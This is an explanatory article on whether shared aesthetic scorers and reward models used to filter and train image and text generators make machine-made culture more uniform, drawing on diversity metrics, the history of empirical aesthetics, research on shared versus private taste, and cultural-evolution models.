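# Learned taste models and the homogenization of machine-generated culture

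## What the question is and how sameness is measured

A taste model is a computer model that learns from people's ratings or choices to predict how good a picture or piece of writing is. Developers of generators, the AI systems that produce pictures or text on request, use taste models in place of human judges. They can use a taste model's scores to choose the examples a generator learns from, reward it for some outputs over others, and rank finished generators. Developers often reuse someone else's taste model, so the preferences of a few raters can influence many pictures. The question is whether this reuse makes generated works more alike, and whether it narrows what people make and like.

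One taste model, the LAION aesthetics predictor, has done all three jobs for a single family of generators. It estimates how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann reported in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that LAION used it to sort 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions, and about 600 million scored 5 or higher. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used picture generator, trained its first version on those 600 million. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion further to raise the predictor's score, using prompts about 45 common animals, and they reported the results as that same score. The score rose, and the generator went from producing naturalistic pictures to producing artistic drawings. Black and colleagues mention that the highest-rated pictures in the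 predictor's training data were mostly artwork, which probably explains the change.

The aim was to compare training algorithms, so plotting the reward was fair. But a rising score on the predictor does not show that people liked the drawings better, or that the drawings were more alike than the earlier pictures.

Researchers still work this way. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training set for picture generators that excludes web pictures scoring below 5.0 on the 2022 predictor. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an aesthetic score as the reward and compares training methods by the hours each needs to reach a score of 7. Newer scorers are used the same way. In *CropReward* (2026), a single model of people's preferences about image cropping selects the training examples, rewards the cropping system and supplies average scores for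 eight existing systems. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and object that generators learn from a "one-size-fits-all measure of aesthetic appeal".

### Generators, filters and rewards

A generator learns from a training set, which for picture generators is a very large collection of captioned images. Many picture generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. What a picture generator can draw depends heavily on its training set.

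Developers seldom train on everything they collect. They use a quality filter, a rule or model that decides which items enter the training set. Aubin and colleagues started with 2.9 billion image–text pairs and kept 103.8 million. Their first step, which applied a minimum resolution and the aesthetic cutoff, cut the two largest sources from about 2.8 billion pictures to roughly 91 million, or 3 percent. *LACON* (2026) calls "filter-first" the prevailing approach and proposes instead keeping the low-scoring pictures and giving the generator each picture's quality score as an extra input during training.

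Post-training follows this first broad training and aims to make outputs preferred, useful or safe. The developer has the generator produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The score can come from two kinds of taste model. An aesthetic predictor scores a picture without regard to the prompt, so an attractive picture of a castle scores well even if the user asked for a bicycle. A reward model scores an output for a given prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) draws this contrast between the LAION predictor and HPSv2, a reward model built from people's choices between two pictures for the same prompt. Developers can use either kind as a reward, as the animal experiment showed.

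Many reward models rest on an old formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score $s$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 1 means about 73 percent prefer A, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent do. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a reward model of this type fitted to around 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators.

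The formula also suggests how a reward could reduce variety even when the raters' tastes varied. Suppose 73 percent of voters prefer pictures in style A and 27 percent prefer style B. The reward model correctly scores A higher. A generator that only maximizes the score will then produce A every time, and the 27 percent will get nothing they prefer. Whether real training goes that far depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for the score and on what constrains the generator.

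Both the scoring and the measurement of variety rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture or text, computed so that similar items lie close together. The LAION predictor scores a picture using only its embedding from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and captions in a common space. The predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results.

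### Four claims about sameness

Homogenization means a fall in diversity relative to a stated comparison. People discussing AI and culture often conflate four claims in which the word has different meanings.

Homogenization may mean that one generator's outputs grow more alike, which is a fall in within-model diversity, or that different generators grow more alike, which is a fall in across-model diversity. Either kind of diversity can be low while the other is high. If one generator draws only harbors and another draws only castles, neither has any variety in subject, but they have nothing in common. Two generators that both draw harbors, castles and eight other subjects in equal proportion are each varied, but a user who switches from one to the other gains no variety.

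The remaining claims are about people. One is that the works people make with AI may grow more alike. This could be false even if a generator's default outputs are similar, because a person writes the prompt, rejects most of the outputs and edits the rest. Every writer in a group could also produce a better story with AI while the group's stories become more similar, so a study of individual quality can't show whether the works are growing more alike. The other claim is that what people like may grow more alike, and testing it requires evidence about their ratings and choices, not just the works. An audience that sees the same look everywhere might come to expect it or get sick of it.

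### How one could lead to another

The argument linking these claims to taste models is a causal chain. Raters judge some pictures or texts. A taste model turns their judgments into a score, which may erase disagreement among them. Developers use the score to filter, reward or rank, so the generator produces more of what scores well. If several developers use the same taste model, or different ones that learned from similar people, their generators shift in the same direction. People who write and draw with those generators keep part of the output. Others see it, which may change what they like.

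The chain can become a loop, because generated pictures enter new training sets. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a collection that admits a generated picture only if an aesthetic predictor scores it above 5.5. About 13 percent of the pictures in MONET come from three other generators. The judgments at the start of the chain can also come from models. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes an in-house aesthetic scorer built from pairwise comparisons by people or by models and applied to a pool of 600 million images.

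Any link can fail. A filter that mostly removes blurred or tiny pictures might not change the range of styles. A generator's output may narrow at the default settings while its users still steer it toward many different results. Shared training data is the most obvious rival explanation for the same outcome. LAION's web collection, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, supplies 46.3 million of MONET's 103.8 million pictures. Two generators trained on the same web pages will resemble each other to some degree even without a taste model, so similarity between generators is weak evidence about its cause.

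### Measuring variety

The most common measure starts from embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. To describe a whole set of outputs, a researcher averages the cosine similarity over every pair, which means 1,225 pairs for fifty outputs. A higher average, called the mean pairwise cosine similarity, indicates less variety.

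The measure takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to define categories of output in advance, but its scores depend on the embedding used. Aubin and colleagues removed near-duplicates using an embedding designed to detect copies, and found by inspection that pairs scoring above 0.75 were crops, mirror images, color shifts and the like. The same threshold may not identify near-duplicates in an embedding built to capture subject matter, where two different photographs of dogs could score as high.

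Very different sets of outputs can also have the same average similarity. Suppose nine of ten outputs are identical and the tenth is unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0 to the others. Of the 45 pairs, 36 score 1 and nine score 0, so the mean is 0.8. Ten moderately different outputs have the same mean if every pair scores 0.8, but most people would see them as variations on a theme rather than nine copies and an outlier.

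The other common approach sorts outputs into kinds and looks at the shares. If kind $i$ has share $p_i$, the Shannon entropy of the set is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Shannon entropy, $H$, is 0 when everything is of one kind and grows as items spread across more kinds or more evenly among them. Since entropy is hard to picture, researchers often convert it into an effective number, $e^H$, which is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy.

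Suppose a generator, asked for pictures of a town, returns 50 percent photographs, 30 percent oil paintings and 20 percent cartoons. The three terms of the sum are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the entropy is 1.03 and the effective number is about 2.8, close to the 3 that equal shares would give. After further training, the shares are 92, 7 and 1 percent. The terms are then 0.077, 0.186 and 0.046, so the entropy is 0.31 and the effective number is about 1.4. The effective number has fallen by about half, even though the generator still produces all three kinds of picture.

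The effective number also separates within-model diversity from across-model diversity. The harbor generator and the castle generator each have an effective number of 1, and their outputs pooled in equal amounts have 2. The two generators that share ten subjects have 10 each and 10 when pooled. Dividing the pooled number by the single-generator number gives 2 for the pair with nothing in common and 1 for the interchangeable pair.

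The effective number also has weaknesses. It depends on how finely the researcher sorts, because "painting" can count as one kind or twenty. It treats all kinds as equally different, so replacing photographs with cartoons changes it no more than replacing oils with watercolors. And very different sets can have the same value, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, part of a dispute over how uniform language models are. Two equally common kinds give 2, while one kind with 88 percent of the items and twelve others with 1 percent each give about 1.9. Readers also need the share of the largest kind to tell these cases apart.

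Small samples make a generator look narrower than it is. A kind of work that makes up 1 percent of its output will be missing from about 60 percent of samples of fifty. Comparisons therefore need samples of equal size.

### Why a similarity figure needs a comparison

Stories written in response to the same request tend to be similar, even when the writers have never met. If a hundred people each wrote a short story about a lighthouse keeper, nearly all the stories would be in the same language, be about the same length, and contain a lamp, the sea and a lonely person. Their embeddings would therefore lie close together. If a hundred stories from a generator have a mean similarity of 0.8, it is impossible to tell from that number alone how much of the similarity comes from a lack of invention and how much from the shared request.

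The missing element is a null, the value one would expect if the suspected effect were absent. Schaeffer and colleagues write that "a similarity threshold without a null distribution is not a measurement". The choice of null matters as much as having one. Stories about lighthouse keepers will always look alike next to recipes or tax advice, so with a null based on unrelated texts, the stories of almost any competent writer, human or machine, would seem too similar. A stricter null uses answers to the same request that express different ideas. Even word-for-word identical answers don't necessarily show homogenization. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people who complete the phrase "as busy as a" will often give the same answer too.

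Each of the four claims calls for its own comparison.

| What may have grown more alike | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| The outputs of one generator | The same generator on the same prompts before the reward training |
| The outputs of different generators | Generators with similar training data but no taste model in common |
| Works people make with AI | Works by similar people on the same task without AI |
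| What people like | The preferences of similar people who have not seen the AI output |

The comparison for different generators is the hardest to get, because it may require training large systems twice. The comparison for people's preferences gets harder every year, because fewer people have never seen AI output.

Researchers also have to decide whether they mean sameness of surface form or of ideas. Surface form includes wording, length and sentence rhythm in text, and palette, lighting and finish in pictures. Ideas are what a work is about or proposes, such as its plot, its argument, or what a metaphor about time compares it to. Works can be alike in one way without being alike in the other, as when two stories share a plot but hardly a phrase. An embedding mixes form and ideas in proportions that nobody sets, so a change in the average similarity between embeddings may come from either.

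To measure ideas separately, researchers have people or a language model label the central idea of each work, then compute the effective number over the labels. Labelers can disagree, and some works have no single central idea. Labels can still reveal a change that another measure misses, but they can also miss changes in style. In the animal experiment by Black and colleagues, the prompts fixed the subjects while the reward changed the style, so a count of the animals depicted would have shown no loss of variety, however uniform the drawings had become.

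## Scoring beauty before generative AI, 1876 to 2018

The taste models of the 2020s grew out of two older lines of work. Starting in the 1870s, psychologists and mathematicians looked for properties that make an object pleasing to people in general. Starting in the 2000s, computer scientists trained models to predict the average rating of a photograph. Both lines of work assume that people agree enough for a single score to be meaningful, and psychologists have since measured that agreement.

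### From rectangles to a formula

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and psychologist, founded experimental aesthetics with his *Vorschule der Aesthetik* (1876). He worked "from below", asking people what they liked instead of deriving beauty from a philosophical principle. In his best-known experiment, he laid out ten rectangles, ranging from a square to a shape 2.5 times as long as it was wide, and asked people which they liked best. About a third chose the rectangle whose sides were in the golden ratio, roughly 1.62 to 1.

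The other two thirds preferred another shape. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, found little evidence that people prefer the golden ratio. Chamberlain also cites a 2010 experiment in which people had stable preferences among rectangles but differed widely from one another.

The American mathematician George Birkhoff tried to calculate beauty from the object alone. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) he defined it as

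$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

where $C$ is complexity, the effort of attention that an object demands, and $O$ is order, the harmony or symmetry that rewards the effort. He wrote separate rules for vases, melodies, poems and other classes of object. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, sets out the rules for polygons:

$$M = \frac{V + E + R + HV - F}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of straight lines on which the polygon's edges lie. $V$ is 1 if the shape is symmetrical about a vertical axis, and $E$ is 1 if it looks well balanced. $R$ adds points for rotational symmetry. For regular shapes it is half the number of turns that bring the shape back to its starting position, up to a maximum of 3. $HV$ is 2 if all the edges run horizontally or vertically, and less if they fit a grid only partly. $F$ subtracts up to 2 points for faults such as very narrow angles.

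A square resting on its side returns to its starting position after four quarter turns, so $R$ is 2. Its order is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 and its edges lie on four lines, so $M$ is 1.5, the highest value any polygon can have. A six-pointed star standing on one point has the same order, but its edges lie on six lines, so its $M$ is 1.

| | Square | Six-pointed star |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical symmetry, $V$ | 1 | 1 |
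| Balance, $E$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation, $R$ | 2 | 3 |
| Fit to a grid, $HV$ | 2 | 1 |
| Faults, $F$ | 0 | 0 |
| Order, $O$ | 6 | 6 |
| Complexity, $C$ | 4 | 6 |
| $O / C$ | 1.5 | 1 |
| $O \times C$ | 24 | 36 |

The last row reflects an objection by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who tested Birkhoff's measure in the early 1940s. He argued that order and complexity both add to pleasure, so the measure should multiply them. The French information theorist Abraham Moles also multiplied them in a 1958 book. Multiplying Birkhoff's own numbers puts the star ahead of the square. Which ranking is right depends on what people enjoy, and that can't be worked out from geometry.

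Psychologists tested Birkhoff's measure against volunteers' preferences, and according to Douchová, none of the experiments confirmed it. Birkhoff had warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far". He had also deliberately excluded personal and cultural associations, so a defender could say that preference was the wrong test. But defending the measure this way means no longer using it to predict what people will like, which is what a developer wants from a taste model.

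### Learning from ratings

By the 2000s, photographers were rating one another's pictures on websites, so researchers could fit a formula to thousands of ratings instead of inventing one. In *Studying Aesthetics in Photographic Images Using a Computational Approach* (2006), Datta, Joshi and colleagues downloaded 3,581 pictures from photo.net, where members scored photographs from 1 to 7. They computed 56 features of each picture, mostly suggested by photographers' rules of thumb. These included average brightness, color saturation, the sharpness of the center relative to the edges, and how much the picture differed from its closest matches in a reference collection.

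For the main test, the researchers excluded pictures with middling scores and trained a classifier to separate those averaging above 5.8 from those averaging below 4.2. Using the best single feature, the saturation of the largest region, it sorted 59.3 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a combination of 15 features, it reached 70.12 percent. Predicting the exact score of every picture was harder. The features accounted for about 28 percent of the variance in scores, but the same method appeared to account for about 6 percent even after the researchers randomly shuffled the scores.

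Members of photo.net also rated originality, but Datta and colleagues dropped those ratings because they nearly duplicated the aesthetic ones. The two average scores differed by more than a point for only 1.1 percent of the pictures. The researchers suspected that members scored quickly from a general impression and that averaging hid individual differences. A model trained on the aesthetic scores alone had no separate information about which pictures people found original.

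Six years later, *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) introduced a dataset about 70 times as large. It contains roughly 255,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, a site where members enter pictures in themed contests and score them from 1 to 10. Each picture has between 78 and 549 votes, 210 on average, and the dataset records how many voters gave each score. AVA became a standard source of training data, including for the LAION aesthetics predictor.

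Learned features soon replaced hand-designed ones, but they were somewhat harder to interpret. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) observed in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* that existing methods gave either accurate or interpretable results. They proposed learning visual attributes that people could name.

In 2018 the Google researchers Hossein Talebi and Peyman Milanfar published NIMA, short for neural image assessment. They took neural networks already trained to recognize objects and retrained them on AVA to predict the share of voters giving each of the ten scores. Training reduced the distance between the predicted and actual distributions:

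$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(P_k - \hat{P}_k\right)^2}$$

$P_k$ is the share of voters who gave a score of $k$ or lower, and $\hat{P}_k$ is the predicted share. Using cumulative shares takes the order of the scores into account. If every voter gives a 5, predicting that they all give a 6 produces a distance of 0.32, while predicting that they all give a 10 produces 0.71.

NIMA was trained on the whole distribution of votes, but it predicted a picture's average score much better than it predicted how much people disagreed about the picture. For its best version, the correlation between predicted and actual values was about 0.6 for the mean score and about 0.2 for the standard deviation, which measures how widely the votes spread.

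### What an average leaves out

Suppose every voter gives one photograph a 5, while half the voters give a second photograph a 2 and the other half give it an 8. Both average 5, so a filter with a cutoff of 5.5 rejects both, although half the voters liked the second one very much.

Disagreement also limits how high an average can go. If 30 percent of voters give a picture a 3, it cannot average 8 on a ten-point scale even if everyone else gives it a 10. A high cutoff therefore favors pictures that few people dislike.

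This matters more because controversial pictures seem to be less conventional than others. Murray and colleagues compared AVA pictures with similar averages and found that those with widely spread votes were more likely to be "edgy or subject to interpretation", while those with closely bunched votes tended to have conventional subjects or styles. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. The researchers drew the pattern from looking at examples and did not measure unconventionality separately, so the evidence is only suggestive. They also found unconventional pictures with high averages, so averaging does not exclude all unusual work.

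Some datasets removed ambiguous cases before any model was trained on them. An earlier collection from the same website kept only the top and bottom tenth of 60,000 photographs by average score. Another dataset kept pictures only if at least eight of ten viewers agreed on whether the quality was high or low. Murray and colleagues found that leaving out training pictures with average scores near 5 gave the same accuracy with fewer examples. This saves computing time, but it is likely to exclude pictures that split voters evenly.

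The scores also lack the context of the contests they came from. Contests titled "At Rest", "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" had some of the lowest average scores in AVA, between 4.7 and 4.9, although the entrants were depicting the assigned theme. Murray and colleagues suggest that gloomy or subdued themes lower people's scores. Votes varied more in contests with specific requirements than in those with a free choice of subject, probably because voters disagreed about how well the entries met the requirements. A model that receives only pictures and scores cannot separate these influences from the quality of the photograph. The researchers warned that without such context "it is difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model".

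Averaging is still useful because it cancels out some of the effect of mood and haste on each person's rating. Datta and colleagues found that their classifier improved as they required more ratings per picture, leveling off at about five. Taylor and colleagues object that AI researchers often treat disagreement as noise when it can come from differences in people's lives. Asking the same people twice can help separate noise from settled preferences, which should stay the same from one session to the next.

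### How much taste people share

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this approach in 2006, having people rate the attractiveness of the same faces on two occasions. He divided the variation in ratings into parts. Shared taste is the variation between faces that raters agree on. Private taste is the part that is particular to one rater and recurs in the second session. Writing $S$ and $P$ for these two variances, the private proportion is

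$$b_1 = \frac{P}{P + S}$$

A second version adds to $P$ the differences in how high raters score overall, in case those differences reflect taste rather than habits in using the scale. Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally. As *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* points out, earlier researchers had mostly studied average ratings, which made facial attractiveness look like a matter of broad agreement.

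Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They showed 95 women 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and repeated the session a week later. Half the women rated the pictures by their own taste, and the other half rated them as they thought people in general would. In the first group, the private proportion was 74 to 79 percent for the paintings and 36 to 44 percent for the faces, depending on the version of the formula. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for the faces, but only 0.64 for the paintings. People seem to have a good idea of which faces others find attractive, and a much weaker idea of which abstract paintings others like.

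The proportions depend on the participants, most of whom were psychology students, and on the pictures. If a researcher shows only faces of similar attractiveness, raters have little to agree about, and private taste appears to account for more of the ratings. The same reasoning applies to a quality filter. People probably agree more when comparing blurred snapshots with finished photographs than when choosing among finished photographs, so a low cutoff reflects more agreement than a high one.

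An average can be very reliable even when individuals agree little. If the typical correlation between two raters is $r$, the reliability of the average of $n$ raters is

$$\alpha = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

In the study by Leder and colleagues, two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2. With 47 raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.92, which matches the figure they reported. With the same level of agreement and 210 raters, the average number of votes in AVA, it would give 0.98. A second group of 210 similar voters would therefore produce almost the same averages, but those averages would poorly predict what any one voter liked.

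Beauty ratings of photographs show the same gap between group and individual agreement. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* describes ratings of a standard image collection in which the averages from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while the typical correlation between individuals was 0.40. *Brain's geometries for movements and beauty judgments* summarizes a follow-up with repeated ratings, in which shared taste accounted for 19 percent of the variance and personal taste for 58 percent.

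Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared faces, natural landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks. In one task people rated the images. In another they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorites on the screen, which tested how much effort they would make to keep looking. Chamberlain reports agreement of 66 percent for faces, 29 percent for landscapes, 12 percent for architecture and 8 percent for art. These figures were calculated differently from Hönekopp's proportions, so only the ordering is comparable.

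Each person's own ratings were about equally consistent in every category, so carelessness about art does not explain the low agreement. In a second experiment, each participant judged both landscapes and building exteriors, and participants again agreed more about landscapes. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behavior in similar ways, whereas responses to art and buildings draw on each person's own experience.

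Chamberlain notes that shared taste can come from common experience, so it need not be inborn. In one study Chamberlain cites, adults preferred symmetrical patterns but four-year-olds did not, although the children paid attention to them. If exposure creates some of the agreement, the amount of shared taste could change as people see more of the same things.

The most recent test, *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), also examined how people's tastes differ, by reanalyzing ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. It considered whether everyone likes the same qualities but weights them differently, or whether some people like the opposite of what most people like. Ratings of faces fitted the first pattern. For art, the main difference was between liking abstract and liking figurative work, and 28 percent of 553 raters fell on the opposite side from the population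 as a whole. These raters were at one end of a continuous range rather than in a separate group.

In a set of 4,070 photographs drawn from AVA and rated again by other people, 29 percent of raters leaned the opposite way from the majority on the main dimension of disagreement. They preferred still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that most people favored. On that dimension, the average rating ran opposite to their preferences. But none of the photograph raters had preferences opposed to the population's overall, and only 9.6 percent of the art raters did.

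Higashi also compared two groups who had judged the same artworks. Among 129 university students in Japan and China, only 3.1 percent had preferences opposed to the population's overall, and adjusting predictions to the individual helped much less than in the first group. So the number of people an average misrepresents depends on the raters as well as the pictures. The comparison could not show whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference.

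## Models of how a culture keeps or loses variety, from 1981

An average score can misrepresent many people's taste without making their culture less varied. Variety also depends on how people copy one another and how often someone makes something new. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out a mathematical theory of these processes, much of it borrowed from population genetics, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). Later models in this tradition give conditions under which copying makes a culture less varied. Those conditions help identify what a shared taste model would have to change to have the same effect.

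### Copying at random

The simplest model assumes that people have no preferences. Each of $N$ people has one variant of something, such as a first name or a pottery motif. In every round, each person either invents a new variant, with probability $\mu$, or copies someone picked at random from the previous round. Researchers call this neutral copying because no variant has an advantage.

Variety disappears anyway. By chance, several people copy one person while nobody copies another, and a variant that nobody copies is lost. Invention replaces some of what chance removes. To find where the two balance, let $F$ be the probability that two people picked at random have the same variant. They match if neither has just invented something and either they copied the same person, which has probability $1/N$, or they copied two people who already matched:

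$$F' = (1-\mu)^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)F\right]$$

When $F$ stops changing, and $\mu$ is small, this gives approximately

$$F = \frac{1}{1 + 2N\mu}$$

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) applies this formula to culture. Its reciprocal, $1 + 2N\mu$, is one kind of effective number, the number of equally common variants that would give the same chance of a match. It gives common variants more weight than the version based on entropy does. For a generator producing 50 percent photographs, 30 percent oil paintings and 20 percent cartoons, it is 2.6, while the entropy version is 2.8.

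| Independent models, $N$ | Invention rate, $\mu$ | Effective number of variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.2 |

In *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, Madsen (2012) puts the turning point at $2N\mu = 1$. One or a few variants dominate below this value, while more variants persist at intermediate shares above it.

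The lower two rows of the table could still describe a population of 1,000. "Models" here means the people others copy from. If 1,000 people all copy from 100 people, chosen afresh each round, any two of them have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a source, just as they would in a population of 100. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, calculate the equivalent number for a population of constant size as

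$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in how many learners copy each person. The more unequal people's influence is, the smaller $N_e$ becomes. History matters too. In one of their examples, a population of 1,000 fell to 10 people ten generations ago and then recovered, which gives it an $N_e$ of about 92. With an invention rate of 0.1, they expect 41 variants there, compared with 223 in a stable population of 500.

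Neutral copying also makes some variants far more popular than others, even when none is better. Most new variants vanish, a few become extremely common, and nobody can foresee which. Bentley and colleagues found this pattern in first names from the 1990 US census. The sample had more female names (4,275) than male names (1,219), and parents had also been introducing new female names at a higher rate, as the model would predict.

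Patent citations fitted the neutral copying model less well than names did, and the model does not adequately describe how decorations on early Neolithic pottery changed over time. Even a good fit doesn't prove that people copy at random. Madsen points out that a population can look neutral when some people follow the majority and others seek novelty, because the two biases cancel out. Madsen's simulations also showed that a collection of objects accumulated over a long period contains more variants than people were using at any one time. Web pictures collected over many years could likewise look more varied than the pictures people are making now.

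### Copying the majority

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added a preference for common variants in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). If a variant has share $p$ and there is one alternative, its share in the next round is

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

$D$ is the strength of the bias. When $D$ is 0, copying is neutral and a variant's expected share of the population doesn't change. When $D$ is positive, the last factor makes that share grow if it is more than half and shrink if it is less.

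Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, explain that the bias has to be disproportionate, so if 60 percent of a group does something, a conformist has a more than 60 percent chance of copying it. A simple conformist rule is to look at three people and do what most of them do, which corresponds to $D = 1$. Under this rule, a variant that starts at 60 percent rises to 65 percent after one round and 97 percent after five. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that a much weaker bias also takes the more common variant to 100 percent in the long run.

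Conformity can still preserve differences between groups. If most potters in one town use spirals and most in another use stripes, conformity makes each town uniform but keeps the towns different. A taste model that favored spirals would push both towns toward them, so it could remove differences that conformity preserves.

These processes are hard to distinguish by their results. Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 people choosing between two variants under ten copying rules. Under two of the rules, popular variants seemed to attract more than their share of copying even though the rules involved no bias towards the majority. Everyone preferred the same variant under one rule and copied at random from the same five people under the other. A popular visual style that spreads this way could therefore reflect conformity, a shared preference or a small number of sources. Acerbi and colleagues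 also note that convincing evidence of conformist copying in people comes mostly from experiments that show participants what others chose, and that such evidence has been hard to find in everyday life.

### Bending towards the same form

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in the 1990s that people rarely copy exactly. They rebuild a story or a picture from what they remember and understand, and the rebuilt versions tend to change in the same direction. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes the resulting theory, cultural attraction, as one of biased transformation instead of selection.

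A simple equation shows the difference. Let $x$ be some measurable feature of a work, such as the saturation of its colors, and suppose each retelling moves it a fraction $c$ of the way towards an attractor, $a$:

$$x' = x + c(a - x)$$

If $c$ is 0.2, the gap between any two versions shrinks by a fifth with each retelling, and after ten retellings 11 percent of it is left. The versions converge even if nobody rejects any of them and none is popular. Random changes during retelling would keep some spread around the attractor.

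Attractors can come from the physical world or from the rest of a culture. Jansson's examples include the major chord, whose notes roughly match frequencies already present in the sound of a voice or a violin. A picture generator could also create an attractor if it gave the same finish to whatever its users described. The results of the animal experiment by Black and colleagues shifted in a common direction, towards drawing.

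### What a shared taste model would change

A taste model could act on selection, invention or the number of independent sources.

| What changes | How a shared taste model could narrow variety | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | One style passes the filter more often than another | All styles pass at the same rate |
| Invention, $\mu$ | Unfamiliar works score low and drop out | Unfamiliar works score as well as familiar ones |
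| Independent sources, $N$ | Generators that people copy from have learned from the same selection | Other differences keep the generators apart |

Selection is the most direct way for a culture to lose variety. Suppose a filter keeps works in style A twice as often as works in style B. If A starts with a 20 percent share, it has 33 percent after one round of filtering. If creators copy only the works that passed, and the same filter judges the copies, A rises to 50, 67 and 80 percent over the next three rounds. Conformity would have made A rarer, because A started as a minority. The later increases occur only if selected works become the examples for new ones, as when developers train generators on selected output.

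A filter's effect on invention depends on whether it removes new work more often than familiar work. If it rejects four out of five new variants but keeps the familiar ones, the effective invention rate falls from 0.005 to about 0.001, and the effective number of variants in a population of 1,000 falls from 11 to 3. A filter that removes 80 percent of everything makes the collection smaller but leaves the proportion of new work unchanged, so the size of the cut is a poor measure of lost variety.

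Counting independent sources is harder. A generator used by 1,000 people differs from one person whom they all copy, because it has learned from a huge number of works and can give each user something different. If within-model diversity is high, people could all use it and still make varied work. But a shared evaluator can make people's choices more alike even when their ideas come from different places. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research on groups of people and machines, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) note that when many people use the same model to propose and rank ideas, their selection pressures become correlated.

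People's choices can also narrow the results. Youngblood and colleagues describe an analysis of 130,882 chains of pictures on Artbreeder, a site where users remix one another's AI-generated images. Users tended to remix simpler and less novel pictures, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The chains drifted towards a limited set of themes. The generator made some pictures easier to reach than others, and users chose which of those to build on.

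### Population size and skill

In the models so far, one variant is better than another only because someone prefers it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich studied skills, which people can perform well or badly. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he wanted to explain why Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas separated the island from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools but stopped about 3,500 years ago.

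In Henrich's model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, typically by an amount $\alpha$, but their results vary, and $\beta$ measures the spread. Occasionally someone does better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and everyone learns from that person next. The average skill changes in each round by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

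A larger population helps because it has more chances of a lucky success. Skill improves only if $N$ is greater than

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* compares a simpler skill, for which $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, with a harder one, for which it is 9. The simpler skill needs about 620 learners to keep from declining, and the harder one about 4,550. If a population falls from 5,000 to 1,000, people keep getting better at the simpler skill, though more slowly, but start to lose the harder one.

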